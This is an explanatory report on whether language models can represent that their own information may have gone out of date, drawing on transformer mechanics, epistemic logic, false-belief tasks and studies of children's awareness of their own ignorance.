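# Self-modelling in AI systems: whether language models can represent their own changing epistemic state

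## Background: what a language model can know about its own knowledge

You are in a room with three other people, and you watch one of them put an apple in a box. You leave, the others stay, and a few minutes later somebody asks you what is in the box. Your best guess is still an apple, since you saw it go in and nobody has told you that it was taken out. But you can no longer claim to know, because anyone in the room could have moved it after you left. If the answer matters and a friend is still in the room, it makes sense to ask them.

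Most adults make this adjustment without effort. They have to keep track of both the box and themselves: what they saw, when they stopped seeing it, and what may have happened since. Self-modelling means representing facts about oneself well enough to act on them. The question is whether large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, can model their own epistemic state (what they know, believe or are ignorant of at a given moment) and keep track of it as it changes. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) gives reason for doubt. It tested 28 models on scenarios like this one. When they had to act immediately, the best models kept track of what a teammate knew but not of whether they still knew something themselves.

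### Weights, context and written reasoning

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that the model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness"), and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, which update each token's numbers using the text before it. The numbers for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token that could come next. One run from input text to next token is called a forward pass. To produce a paragraph, the model adds the chosen token to the text and runs again, once for each token.

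All the information a language model can use comes from its weights or its context. The weights are billions of numbers set during training. They hold what the model learned from its training text, such as grammar, capital cities and how stories about boxes tend to go, and they do not change after training. The context is the text the model is currently processing, which can include instructions, the conversation so far, documents, search results and the model's own output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the context window a "working memory" in its documentation. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison, but stresses that the model itself remembers nothing between calls. The model behaves like a mathematical function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a without itself changing.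 A chatbot seems to remember your last message because its software sends the model the whole conversation again at every turn.

Some products also carry notes from one conversation to the next. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives the example of a user who states a preference on Tuesday and finds it respected on Thursday, because the software has added Tuesday's note to the new context. Like the memory of the apple, the note was true when the model wrote it but may be out of date, since the user may have changed their mind on Wednesday.

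A language model reads a sentence in its context instead of seeing the apple, and reads another, "You leave the room," instead of leaving. In Ackerman's game, the narrator doesn't report what happens inside while the player is outside, so the model knows no more about those events than the player whose part it takes. The sentence about the apple remains just as legible at the end of the story, even if it is no longer true. To treat its information as possibly out of date, the model has to consider the order of events and who stayed behind.

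A transformer, the network design behind modern language models, can do only a limited amount of computation in one forward pass, because it has a fixed number of layers and information moves only upwards through them. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) illustrates this with parity, the question of whether a row of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. A person would go along the row and keep a running answer. A transformer can instead combine neighbouring digits in the first layer, pairs of pairs in the second, and so on, so that n digits take log₂ n layers, or ten layers for 1,024 digits. It doesn't need a running record because it can look back over its entire input and work out the current state from scratch. However, proofs show that a transformer of bounded depth cannot solve some problems, including tracking a changing state, without intermediate steps.

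Writing supplies those steps. When a model produces text before it answers, in a separate reasoning trace or openly in its reply, each token it writes becomes input to the first layer. A conclusion that took all the layers to reach, such as "I left while the others were still inside", is then available from the first layer onward. The text serves as working memory, like a sheet of paper for someone doing long division. Memory may be only part of the benefit. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) separates research that treats written reasoning as memory from research that treats it as extra computation. The two are easy to confuse because a model that writes a hundred tokens gains both a hundred tokens of notes and a hundred more forward passes.

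Models can be much more accurate when they reason in writing before answering. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Can't Jev Decide?*, gave models logs of people joining and leaving projects, and asked which projects one person belonged to at the end. When that person had two or more changes, Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model, answered 77% correctly in a single forward pass and 96% when it could reason in writing first. Jev, a commercial model built to choose among given options in one pass, combined sixteen changes without an error when the log held only that person's entries, but its accuracy fell to 61% when other people's similar entries were mixed in. On *WMIP* (2026), a test modelled on human working-memory tasks, accuracy also falls as changes accumulate if models answer without written steps. The apple story has only one placement and one departure, so if a model gets it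 wrong, the cause cannot be a long list of changes or many similar records.

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a model's written reasoning may not show its actual internal state. A model could write that it may be missing something because people often write that in similar situations. Tests that require the model to act without first writing out its reasoning remove this possibility, but they also remove the help that writing gives the model.

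### Knowledge, true belief, false belief and ignorance

People use the word "know" loosely in everyday speech, but the experiments require a stricter definition. Ackerman's definitions are convenient because they depend only on who saw what.

If an apple is put in a box, a person *knows* what is in the box if they saw the apple go in and have not left the room since. A person who saw it go in and then left has a belief about what is there. This is a *true belief* if nobody touches the box. It becomes a *false belief* if somebody swaps the apple for a ball, though nothing about the person who left has changed. A person who left before the apple arrived, and never saw anything go into the box, is *ignorant* of its contents.

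Whether your belief about the apple is true depends only on what happened behind the door. Your memory, best guess and degree of confidence are the same either way. Nobody can tell by introspection which of their own beliefs are true, and the apple scenario only requires you to notice that you have gone from knowing to merely believing. Your belief is now an out-of-date belief in the sense used here, meaning that it was true when you formed it but an unseen change may since have made it false. Someone inside the room can check your belief against the box.

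By this strict standard, nobody knows that their car is still where they parked it this morning, though people say they know such things all the time. How much doubt an absence should raise depends on what could have happened in the meantime. An apple left among three people who could move it gives a clearer reason for doubt than a locked car does.

### Sally and Anne

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs and intentions to oneself and others, and to use them to predict or choose actions. The classic test is the false-belief task. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and Sally returns. A child who has watched this must say where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move, but a child who cannot yet separate Sally's belief from the facts will point to the box. Heinz Wimmer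 and Josef Perner introduced the task in 1983, using a boy named Maxi and some chocolate. Keller and Eisenmann report that children develop this understanding between the ages of four and six. They also review a series of results in which language models do well on written versions of the task, and the concern that the stories were in the models' training data. In the false-belief task, the child has seen everything and knows where the marble is, whereas the apple scenario puts the test subject in Sally's place.

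### Three abilities that go by the name of self-modelling

Research on language models uses "self-modelling" and related terms such as "metacognition" (monitoring one's own cognition and using the result) for several abilities that are largely unrelated in the case of the box.

Self-modelling can refer to any of three abilities. The first is judging how likely one's own answer is to be right. A model does this well if, for instance, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The second is predicting one's own behaviour, such as whether one would give the same answer if a line of the question were changed. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) uses the term in this sense. It counts a model as successful whenever the model's reports about its behaviour match what it then does, whether those reports draw on inside information or on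 general knowledge of how language models behave. The third ability, and the subject of this report, is tracking whether one's information is still current. Here, "self-modelling" without further qualification mainly means this third ability.

Models have had real but uneven success with confidence and self-prediction, but this does not show that they would succeed in the box example. A model asked about the apple might correctly predict that it will answer "an apple", but that prediction carries no information about whether the box still holds one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction. It interprets the self-prediction results as showing that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling other models, but not as showing any explicit awareness of their own processing.

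Confidence looks more promising, since doubt about a stale memory is a kind of low confidence. But a model's confidence can reflect one source of error and miss another, as Yang and colleagues found. They attached a one-line summary of the final state to their project logs, and in some logs the summary left out the last change. Where the outdated state was among the options, Jev chose it in 61% to 100% of cases, depending on the log. To test whether Jev's confidence dropped when this happened, they used AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked wrong answer comes with less confidence than a randomly picked right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The score was 0.83 for mistakes Jev made unaided but 0.53 for mistakes it took from the outdated summary. On logs with just two changes, the latter score fell to 0.26, which means that Jev tended to be more confident when it followed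 the outdated summary than when it answered correctly.

This case differs slightly from the apple in the box. Jev could have found the missing change by checking the log, whereas the person outside the room has nothing to check against and must notice a gap. If anything, the apple case seems harder to detect with a confidence signal, because no line of the text contradicts what it says about the apple. A model may well be confident simply because the story states so plainly where the apple went.

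### What "represents" means

This report uses words like "knows", "believes" and "represents" without implying that a model has an inner life. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that functional capacities such as metacognition could in principle exist without consciousness. Researchers don't need to settle whether a model experiences anything to study whether it registers that it has been absent.

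Experimenters can test whether a model represents its own lack of current information by observing its behaviour or taking measurements inside the network. Van Duijn and colleagues separate three levels of evidence, which they illustrate with the Maxi story. For behavioural evidence, researchers ask the model where Maxi will look for the chocolate and score the answer. The model can answer correctly either by keeping track of Maxi's belief or because it has seen the story before. For representational evidence, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to identify from the numbers inside the network where Maxi *thinks* the chocolate is, separately from where it is. A probe can succeed by relying on information that the model never uses. For mechanistic evidence, researchers therefore alter those numbers and check whether the answer shifts to the other cupboard. This last kind of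 evidence is the strongest, but there is little of it so far, partly because collecting it requires access to a model's weights.

Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. A child may fail a false-belief task because the question is confusingly worded, and a model may fail because of the format in which it has to reply. A wrong answer about the apple is therefore evidence against self-modelling only if an experimenter has shown that the model understood the rules and could work out the right action when told plainly who knows what, but still acted as if it had never left the room.

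## Knowing that something may have changed unseen

Someone who leaves the room should revise the belief "there is an apple in the box" to "there was an apple in the box when I left". Revising the belief and then using it takes five steps, and a person or a model can go wrong at each of them.

1. Keep what you last observed, and when you observed it. The philosopher John Pollock designed a reasoning program called OSCAR, and Pollock's *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World* describes perception as a series of momentary snapshots. If OSCAR had stored "the apple is in the box" at noon and "the apple is not in the box" at one o'clock, the two beliefs would have contradicted each other. Pollock's solution was to attach a time to each. An agent that drops the time has only the bare claim about the apple, with no sign of how old it is.

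2. Register that you have stopped observing. In a well-known experiment by Simons and Chabris, people counted the passes in a basketball video, and about half of them failed to see a person in a gorilla costume walk through the players. Belardinelli and Bolander (2023), in *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents*, describe one such viewer, Ann, who is not paying attention to whether there is a gorilla but believes that she is. A model that has left the room and treats itself as still watching the box makes Ann's mistake.

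3. Recognise that something could have changed the fact in the meantime. You may be well aware that you left, and still not consider that the people you left behind can open a box.

4. Downgrade "I know" to "I last saw". Most people would agree that shops change their opening hours, but may still tell a friend that the bakery closes at six, having last looked two years ago.

5. Act on the downgrade by checking, asking or hedging. Someone who admits to being unsure about the apple, and then answers "an apple" without asking the friend beside the box, has got everything right except the part that helps.

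An experimenter who observes only the final action cannot tell which of these steps went wrong.

### The assumption that things stay as they were

Belief persistence means continuing to believe what you last observed until something speaks against it. Braüner (2013), in *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in False-Belief Tasks*, calls this a "principle of inertia" and uses it to work out what Sally will think about her marble. The central rule is:

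B φ(t) ∧ t < u ∧ ¬B ¬φ(u) → D φ(u)

Here φ(t) means that the marble is in the basket at time t, B means "believes" and D means "deduces". If Sally believes that the marble is in the basket at time t, and at a later time u she does not believe that it has gone, then she deduces that it is still there. Another rule turns whatever she deduces into a belief. Sally does not believe that the marble has gone, so a child who applies these rules to her correctly predicts that she will look in the basket.

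The rule predicts Sally's belief well, but it would be bad advice for her. It requires only that she does not believe the marble has gone, regardless of whether anyone had the chance to take it.

There are nevertheless good reasons to assume, most of the time, that things have not changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a program given two facts, that painting an object changes its colour and that moving it changes its position. If the program moves a red object into the garden, it cannot deduce that the object is still red, because neither fact rules out that moving things changes their colour. A programmer could list every property that each action leaves unchanged, but M actions and N properties would require almost M × N such statements, or nearly 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties. AI researchers instead looked for ways to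 express one general default, the "common sense law of inertia", which lets a program assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that some actions, such as detonating a bomb in a room, change a great deal, and that whether "most" properties survive an action depends on which properties you count. But the default assumption that most do survive is usually right for ordinary actions and properties, and a robot that instead re-examined all its beliefs every time it moved an arm would never finish even a simple task such as making tea.

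The law of inertia is also correct about the apple, since leaving the room does not move it. But the law covers only the effects of actions you know about. To conclude that the apple is still in the box, you also have to assume that nobody did anything to it while you were away. That assumption is much riskier, and knowing that your own leaving didn't move the apple does not support it.

### Knowledge as a set of possible worlds

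Logicians usually describe knowledge in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi, 2026) uses an account in which an agent knows something if it is true in every world the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. If you cannot rule out a world in which the box is empty, you do not know that it holds an apple.

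Dynamic epistemic logic adds events to epistemic logic and treats uncertainty about them in the same way as uncertainty about worlds. In one of Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi's examples, Anne leaves a letter closed, but Bob cannot tell whether she has read it. He has to allow for the possibility that she has, so an event that never took place limits what he knows.

At the start there is one world, in which the apple is in the box, and you know it. Once you are outside, there are two possible events: nothing happens, or someone moves the apple. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi (2008), in *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change*, describe a similar case, in which Bill flips a coin and Anne considers it possible that he did. They draw arrows for Anne in both directions between "flip" and "skip", the event in which nothing happens, because whichever occurs, she cannot exclude the other.

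We can work out what you know afterwards by combining the starting world with each event that could have happened in it. This gives two new worlds, one with the apple in the box and one without. An arrow connects two new worlds if arrows connect both the old worlds and the events they came from. You cannot tell the events apart, so each new world has arrows to both new worlds. The apple is in the box in only one of them, so you do not know that it is there. This is true in both worlds, because they have the same arrows, so you also know that you do not know.

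*Seeing is Believing* (Bolander, 2014) works through the Sally–Anne story with the same two events, and only the arrows differ. When Anne moves the marble, Sally has a single arrow, which leads to the event in which nothing happens. The table uses the apple for both cases, and each arrow leads from what is actually true to what the agent considers possible.

| | Agent who allows for a move | Sally |
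|---|---|---|
| Before leaving | in the box → in the box | in the box → in the box |
| Event: someone moves it | moved → moved or nothing | moved → nothing |
| Event: nothing happens | nothing → moved or nothing | nothing → nothing |
| Afterwards, if someone moved it | gone → gone or in the box | gone → in the box |
| Afterwards, if nobody did | in the box → gone or in the box | in the box → in the box |
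| What the agent makes of it | does not know, and knows that | believes it is in the box, and takes this for knowledge |

If someone has moved the apple, Sally's belief that it is in the box is false. She still takes that belief for knowledge, because in the only world she considers possible, the apple is in the box and she believes that it is. If nobody has moved the apple, she considers the same world possible and happens to be right.

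### Knowing that you do not know

*Negative introspection* is the principle that an agent who does not know something knows that they do not know it (¬Kφ → K¬Kφ, where K means "knows"). It holds automatically in systems like Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi's, where an agent who cannot tell one world from another also cannot tell the second from the first. *Epistemic Logic* reports that Jaakko Hintikka, a founder of modern epistemic logic, accepted that people who know something know that they know it, but found negative introspection implausible.

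One reason for doubt is that someone in one situation may be able to rule out a second, while someone in the second cannot rule out the first. The textbook *Logic 2* compares a person who knows that they have hands with a brain in a vat that has the same experiences. If the person really does know that they have hands, they can rule out being a brain in a vat. The brain cannot rule out having hands, so it does not realise how little it knows. Sally is in the same position on a smaller scale, because she does not know where the marble is and has no sign that she doesn't know.

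A model that leaves the room and still claims to know what is in the box makes the same mistake as Sally. Ackerman interprets the failures on the self-knowledge task in much this way, as a specific difficulty with representing that things could have changed without the player's knowledge. Such a model might still describe Sally's mistake perfectly, because it has read in the story that the marble was moved. Sally can avoid the mistake only by considering, before anyone tells her anything, that Anne might have moved the marble.

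Bolander's logic shows that a system can easily take account of an agent's absence without having the agent allow for unseen changes. In the initial version, Sally missed the move even if she had never left the room, because her ignorance was built into the event itself. Bolander corrected this by making the arrows depend on who is watching, so that Sally sees the marble move if she stays and believes that nothing happened if she leaves. This suits the false-belief task, but it makes everyone who is absent believe that nothing happened. A more cautious agent would need arrows to both events, the move and nothing happening, whenever she is outside.

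The two-world picture also fails to distinguish a person who saw the apple and left from a person who never knew whether there was an apple, since both afterwards consider the same two worlds possible. Gattinger (2019), in *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL*, points out that agents in this logic never know the past explicitly. Gattinger's method offers a way around this by keeping a copy of the old value of any fact that changes. In one example, two people see a coin lying heads up. Someone then tosses it and shows the result to only one of them. The other can no longer tell whether it is heads or tails, but the stored copy still records heads in every state they consider possible. Writing p for "the coin is heads" and p° for the copy, they know p° but not p, which is the formal equivalent of "I last saw". Gattinger notes that the old value is often irrelevant and shows how to remove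 it, but for someone outside the room it is the best evidence they have.

### How quickly information goes out of date

Possible worlds tell you whether to doubt, but not how much. Suppose that a fact changes at a constant average rate r. The chance that it changes during a very short time Δt is then about rΔt, and the chance that it does not is 1 − rΔt. A longer time t contains t/Δt such intervals, so the chance of getting through all of them without a change is (1 − rΔt)^(t/Δt). As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

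exp(−rt).

In an illustrative case, a share price changes every ten seconds on average and a published regulation every five years. A price you have read has a 90% chance of still being current after one second, 37% after ten seconds and about 0.25% after a minute. For the regulation, the chance is 99.95% after a day, 82% after a year and 37% after five years. The chance depends on rt, the rate of change multiplied by the age of the information, which is thirty times as large for a price read a minute ago as for a regulation read a year ago.

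Belief persistence amounts to setting r to zero, which is Sally's mistake in another form. The opposite mistake is to doubt everything equally, as if last year's regulation were as likely to be out of date as last year's share price. A good estimate of r also has to change with the circumstances. Share prices stop moving when the exchange closes, many regulations change on dates announced in advance, and how likely the apple is to be moved depends on who is in the room.

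If a right answer earns V points and asking loses you c points, asking raises your expected score only when the chance that your information is wrong, multiplied by V, is greater than c. This assumes that the person you ask knows the answer and tells you the truth. In Ackerman's game, a right answer earns one point and a question loses half a point. A player who cared only about the expected score should therefore ask only if they thought it more likely than not that the contents had changed. Not asking doesn't by itself prove that a player thinks like Sally, because they may have understood that they no longer know and simply thought a change unlikely.

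### When no news is not good news

If your friend calls through the door that someone has eaten the apple, you will stop believing that it is in the box. So will Sally, since Braüner's rule no longer applies once she believes the contrary. Expecting an unseen change is a different ability from revising a belief when evidence arrives, because it requires you to become less sure when you leave the room, without any evidence that a change took place.

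Van Ditmarsch and Kooi distinguish *epistemic* change, in which people learn more about a world that stays the same (Anne looks at the coin), from *ontic* change, in which the world itself changes (Bill flips it). AI researchers often call these belief revision and belief update. If someone moves the apple while you are outside, that is an ontic change you learn nothing about. You can stop relying on the old facts even though you cannot update your belief to match the new ones.

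This is difficult because the absence of a report is often informative. If a railway timetable lists no train at 10:15, you can safely conclude that there isn't one. Treating whatever your information does not mention as false is called closed-world reasoning, and Braüner notes that Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen have used it to analyse the Smarties task and other false-belief tasks. It works for the timetable because the railway company would have listed the train, but it fails when a change could have happened without anyone reporting it.

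In Ackerman's game, a player who is outside the room still hears who enters or leaves, but hears nothing about the objects inside. The player therefore has to use closed-world reasoning about who is in the room, and assume that Anne is still inside if the story does not mention her leaving. That reasoning does not work for the objects, because Anne may have moved the apple even if the story does not mention it.

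People are not always good at this either. Belardinelli and Bolander cite research in which people who failed to notice something often believed that it had not happened, rather than just being uncertain about it. They model the two reactions separately. If Ann follows a principle of inertia, she has no opinion about a gorilla after the video if she had none before it. If she assumes by default that there are no gorillas in basketball videos, she comes away believing that there was none. With the apple, both reactions lead to the same answer, because you already believed that it was in the box when you left.

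### Three hard cases

Suppose that everyone leaves the room together and you lock the door behind you, with the only key in your pocket. By the strict definition used so far, you stop knowing what is in the box once you leave. But if nothing could have changed the apple's position, there is only one event to consider and no reason to downgrade your knowledge. Ackerman's scenarios avoid this problem by making the player's information doubtful only when others are still inside. Absence matters only because it usually creates an opportunity for change. That opportunity doesn't have to involve people, since an ice cube in the box could melt while the room was empty.

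Now suppose that Anne takes the apple out of the box and puts it back before you return. Your belief is true, but you were still right to doubt it. The persistence formula gives the chance that nothing has changed, which is not always the chance that the fact still holds. If people take the apple out and put it back at the same rate r, the chance that it is in the box after time t is ½ + ½exp(−2rt). This never drops below one half, even as the chance that nobody has touched the apple falls towards zero.

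The hardest case is a change you could not have imagined. For example, the apple may have fallen through a trapdoor in the box into the cellar. No list of possible events will ever be complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about the law of inertia, whose exceptions are open-ended. Moving an object does not normally change its colour, unless you move it into a pot of paint. Fodor compared the difficulty of knowing when you have considered enough to "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

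You can allow for the apple's disappearance without foreseeing the trapdoor, which would be unreasonable to demand of a person or a model. You can include the possibility that "something else happened to it" and give it a small probability based on how often things in boxes go missing. If people are still in the room, you don't even need that, because you already have an ordinary reason to ask whether the apple is still there. If you lock the apple in an empty room and it falls through a trapdoor, your mistake is about the box rather than about yourself.

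## How questions about oneself differ from questions about others

A question about your own mind can have the same logical structure as a question about somebody else's. In the Smarties task, an experimenter shows a child a closed Smarties tube and asks what is in it. The child says "Smarties" (a kind of sweet), but the tube turns out to contain pencils. Depending on the version of the task, the experimenter then asks either what the child's mother would think was inside if she came in and saw the closed tube, or what the child thought was inside before anyone opened it. The right answer to both questions is "Smarties", but children under about four tend to say "pencils".

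Braüner wrote out the reasoning behind the right answer as a formal proof that covers both versions. In the proof, p means that there are Smarties in the tube, a stands for a point of view, @ₐ means "from the point of view a", and D and B again stand for "deduces" and "believes".

1. @ₐDp: from a, someone deduces from the look of the tube that it holds Smarties.
2. Dp: the child imagines being at a.
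3. Bp: whatever people deduce, they also believe (Dp → Bp).
4. @ₐBp: the child stops imagining, and concludes that someone at a believes there are Smarties in the tube.

The proof shows what the mother would think if a is the mother, and what the child used to think if a is the moment before the tube was opened. As Braüner points out, the pencils do not appear in any line of the proof, so it cannot explain what goes wrong when a child answers "pencils".

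Children also perform similarly on questions about themselves and about others. Helming, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2024), in *Three- and 5-year-old children know their current belief might be wrong*, asked 77 children about another person's false belief and about an earlier false belief of their own. Three-year-olds scored at or below chance on these questions, and five-year-olds scored above it.

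The Smarties question is about a belief the child gave up after seeing the pencils. Answering it looks like an ordinary use of theory of mind if the child can reconstruct their earlier view as they would another person's. But the person who left the apple in the box has to judge a belief they still hold, and has seen nothing that contradicts it. They could use Braüner's proof to establish that they believe there is an apple in the box, but not whether they still know it.

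### Whether the story reports the change

Readers of the Sally–Anne story learn that Sally was away and that the object was moved, so they only have to combine the two facts. In the apple story, they learn only that you were away, so they have to allow for a change that no sentence mentions.

Whose knowledge is in question and whether the story reports the change are separate matters, and they can combine in four ways.

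| | The story reports a change | The story is silent about any change |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | Sally leaves and Anne moves the marble. Where does Sally think it is? | Sally leaves Anne with the marble. Does Sally still know where it is? |
| Oneself | The tube turns out to hold pencils. What did you think was in it? | You leave others with the apple. Do you still know what is in the box? |

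Most false-belief tasks belong in the top left of the table, and the apple scenario belongs in the bottom right. Someone who passes the Sally–Anne task but fails the apple scenario may therefore have trouble reasoning about themselves, about unreported changes, or about both. The top-right question, whether Sally still knows where the marble is, would help to distinguish these possibilities. If they doubt Sally's knowledge but not their own knowledge of the apple, they have difficulty applying the reasoning to themselves. If they are equally sure in both cases, they are probably overlooking unreported changes.

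The two kinds of story also require different reasoning. To predict where Sally will look, you have to set aside your knowledge that the marble is in Anne's box. In the apple story, you have no such knowledge to set aside, but you have to consider an additional possibility. This could make your own case easier. Helming and colleagues argue that standard false-belief tasks are hard for young children partly because the children already know where the object really is, which distracts them from what the other person thinks. Someone outside the room doesn't know where the apple is now, so they don't face this distraction.

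Asking what is in the box would not show whether a reader has allowed for a change, because "an apple" is the right answer for a player who stayed and also the best guess for one who left.

### Three accounts of how people know their own minds

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether people know their own beliefs in the same way as they know other people's. Their theories are about humans, but differ on whether someone could correctly answer questions about other people's beliefs while failing at the same questions about their own.

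Peter Carruthers, in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), argues that people know their own beliefs by interpreting themselves. The argument has two premises:

1. People have a single mind-reading faculty, which evolved for dealing with others.
2. This faculty receives only sensory information, including mental images and inner speech, and has no direct access to beliefs.

It follows that people must work out what they believe from evidence, although they have much more evidence about themselves than about anyone else. Carruthers draws on experiments in which people confidently give wrong explanations for their own behaviour. In one, by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the right, but said they had chosen it for its quality.

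Critics of the second premise object that such errors show only that people sometimes interpret themselves, and that they may have direct access to their own minds the rest of the time. Carruthers replies that people cannot tell by introspection when they are interpreting, and that a theory with one method is simpler than one with two. On his account, someone who is bad at reading other minds should also be bad at reading their own. Someone could read others well and themselves badly only if the evidence about themselves were missing or misleading.

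In *Mindreading* (2003), Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich assume that the mind stores beliefs as representations, a little like sentences. To find out what you believe about the contents of a box, you would then only need to copy the stored sentence, "There is an apple in the box", and put "I believe that" in front of it. Their second premise is that this copying mechanism could be very simple and would need no understanding of other people. They conclude that people have a separate mechanism for monitoring their own mental states, so a person could lose the ability to detect their own mental states but still understand other people's, or the reverse.

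The Smarties results are a problem for this theory. If reading your own beliefs is so simple, three-year-olds should find the question about themselves much easier than the question about their mother. A defender can reasonably reply that the mechanism reads only current beliefs, and the child no longer believes that the tube holds Smarties. But this doesn't solve the apple case, where the mechanism would produce "I believe that there is an apple in the box" both before and after you left the room. To realise that you no longer know, you also need to consider when you last looked and who could have opened the box since, so a mechanism that reads your beliefs perfectly could still leave you just as overconfident.

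In *Simulating Minds* (2006), Alvin Goldman proposes that people can detect their own mental states from the inside and that they understand others by simulation. They imagine being in the other person's position, let their own mind run on the imagined beliefs and desires, and attribute the result to that person. They have to keep their own knowledge out of the simulation, and when they fail, they assume that others know what they know. The theory therefore predicts that errors about others will lean towards one's own view. It also predicts that nobody should recognise another person's ignorance while overlooking their own in exactly the same situation, because people judge what someone else thinks by imagining what they themselves would think.

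Some evidence suggests that young children do that. Goldman can reply that people also use simple rules, such as "someone who hasn't looked doesn't know", and that a child may apply such a rule to others without simulating anything. But if children can answer correctly about others by using rules, their correct answers are no longer evidence for simulation.

Ackerman's models tracked a teammate's knowledge but not their own. This pattern fits Nichols and Stich's theory most easily. It fits Carruthers's theory only if the subject has worse evidence about itself than about the teammate, and it counts against the simplest form of simulation theory. But language models learned about minds from text, so the pattern may have quite different causes in a model than in a child.

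### Children who do not know that they do not know

*Escape from Metaignorance* (Rohwer, Kloo and Perner, 2012) tested whether 92 children, most of them aged three to seven, could recognise their own ignorance. In the most important condition, called partial exposure, a child saw and named two toys, and the experimenter then hid one of them in a box behind a screen, so the child could not know which toy it was. In the other conditions, the child either looked inside the box or saw no toys beforehand. The experimenter then asked whether the child knew which toy was inside. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the last two columns, the correct answer was to admit ignorance.

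| Age | Looked inside | Saw no toys | Saw two toys, but not which one went in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 88% | 97% | 22% |
| 4 | 97% | 84% | 31% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 95% | 93% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Children of all ages usually admitted ignorance when they had seen no toys, so the younger ones were not simply reluctant to say "I don't know". But after seeing two toys, most children under six claimed to know which one was in the box. When the experimenter asked whether they really knew or were just guessing, only 5 of the 45 who had claimed knowledge backed down.

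Rohwer and colleagues considered two explanations. Children might claim to know whenever the risk of being wrong seems low, as it does with only two toys, or they might mistake the ease of thinking of an answer for knowledge. To test these, a second experiment showed 101 children 2, 3, 5 or 10 toys, which raised the chance of a wrong guess from 50% to 90%. The number of toys made no significant difference, which favours the second explanation. In pilot studies, children chose food for a hidden animal that was either a cat or a dog. They could avoid a wrong choice by leaving both a fish and a bone, but children below school age overestimated their knowledge even though they lost a star for doing so.

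Children seem to judge other people's knowledge by a different standard from the one they use for their own. In a 1987 study by Beate Sodian and Heinz Wimmer, which Rohwer and colleagues review, a child and a puppet both saw two balls of different colours but not which one went into a bag. Only 25% of four-year-olds, and none of the older children, said that the puppet knew the colour. When asked about themselves, about 35% of four-year-olds in one experiment and 50% in another claimed to know. Rohwer and colleagues conclude that young children judge other people's knowledge by what those people have seen, but judge their own by whether an answer comes easily to mind.

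The same idea explains an error in the opposite direction. Children who learned that the ball in a bag came from a container of only blue balls said they knew its colour. Those under six denied that another person with the same information knew the colour, apparently because that person had not seen the ball.

The evidence for a gap between self and other is weaker than it looks. The difference between 25% and 35% is modest, and Rohwer and colleagues did not test children on a puppet's knowledge. The gap is larger across two studies by Bradford Pillow and colleagues, in which five-year-olds rated how certain someone could be after seeing both options but not which one was chosen. They rated their own answers 77% to 82% certain and another person's 49%, but the ratings for self and other come from separate studies.

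Gonzales (2015) directly compared questions about oneself with questions about another person, by having a person look into one box but not into another. In the first study, of 66 children, three- and four-year-olds found the version about the other person hard. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Rohwer and colleagues' explanation. If you have never looked into a box and have no idea what it might hold, no answer comes to mind that you could mistake for knowledge.

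Carruthers also gets some support from longitudinal research cited in *Knowing minds* (Kloo, 2020), in which children's early theory of mind came before their understanding of their own memory. We would expect this order if a single faculty served both purposes, but one ability can also come before another when the two are separate.

### Telling a partner that you don't know

The late age in Rohwer and colleagues' results may partly reflect how the experimenter asked. An adult who has just hidden a toy already knows where it is, so asking the child about it is a test rather than a request for information. Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026), in *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, gave the question a purpose. Across four studies with 195 children, an experimenter hid one of three toy animals in a box. In most of the studies, a second adult had to name the animal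 to win a sticker and asked the child for help. The child sat either at a clear window in the box or on a side from which they could not identify the animal.

In the first study, three-year-olds expressed uncertainty on 84% of the trials in which they could not identify the animal and 21% of those in which they could. But the researchers counted hesitant guesses and attempts to peek as uncertainty, whereas those in the later studies counted only explicit denials of knowledge, such as "I don't know" or a shake of the head.

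| Study | Set-up | Three-year-olds who could not identify the animal | Three-year-olds who could see it clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1b | Partner asks; blurry window | 81% | 2% |
| 2 | Partner asks; solid wall | 63% | 3% |
| 3 | No partner; experimenter asks | 45% | 5% |

Three-year-olds can therefore say that they don't know, even after seeing all the possible answers, well before the age of six that Rohwer and colleagues' results suggested. It is less clear whether the partner made the difference. Acknowledgements of ignorance fell from 63% to 45% without one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .11), and 45% is still about twice the 22% in Rohwer and colleagues' youngest group. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the box may have helped, because children could see the animal from one side but not the other. They had also taught the children during a warm-up that it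 was fine to admit ignorance. Oddly, five-year-olds did worse (61%) than three-year-olds in study 1b.

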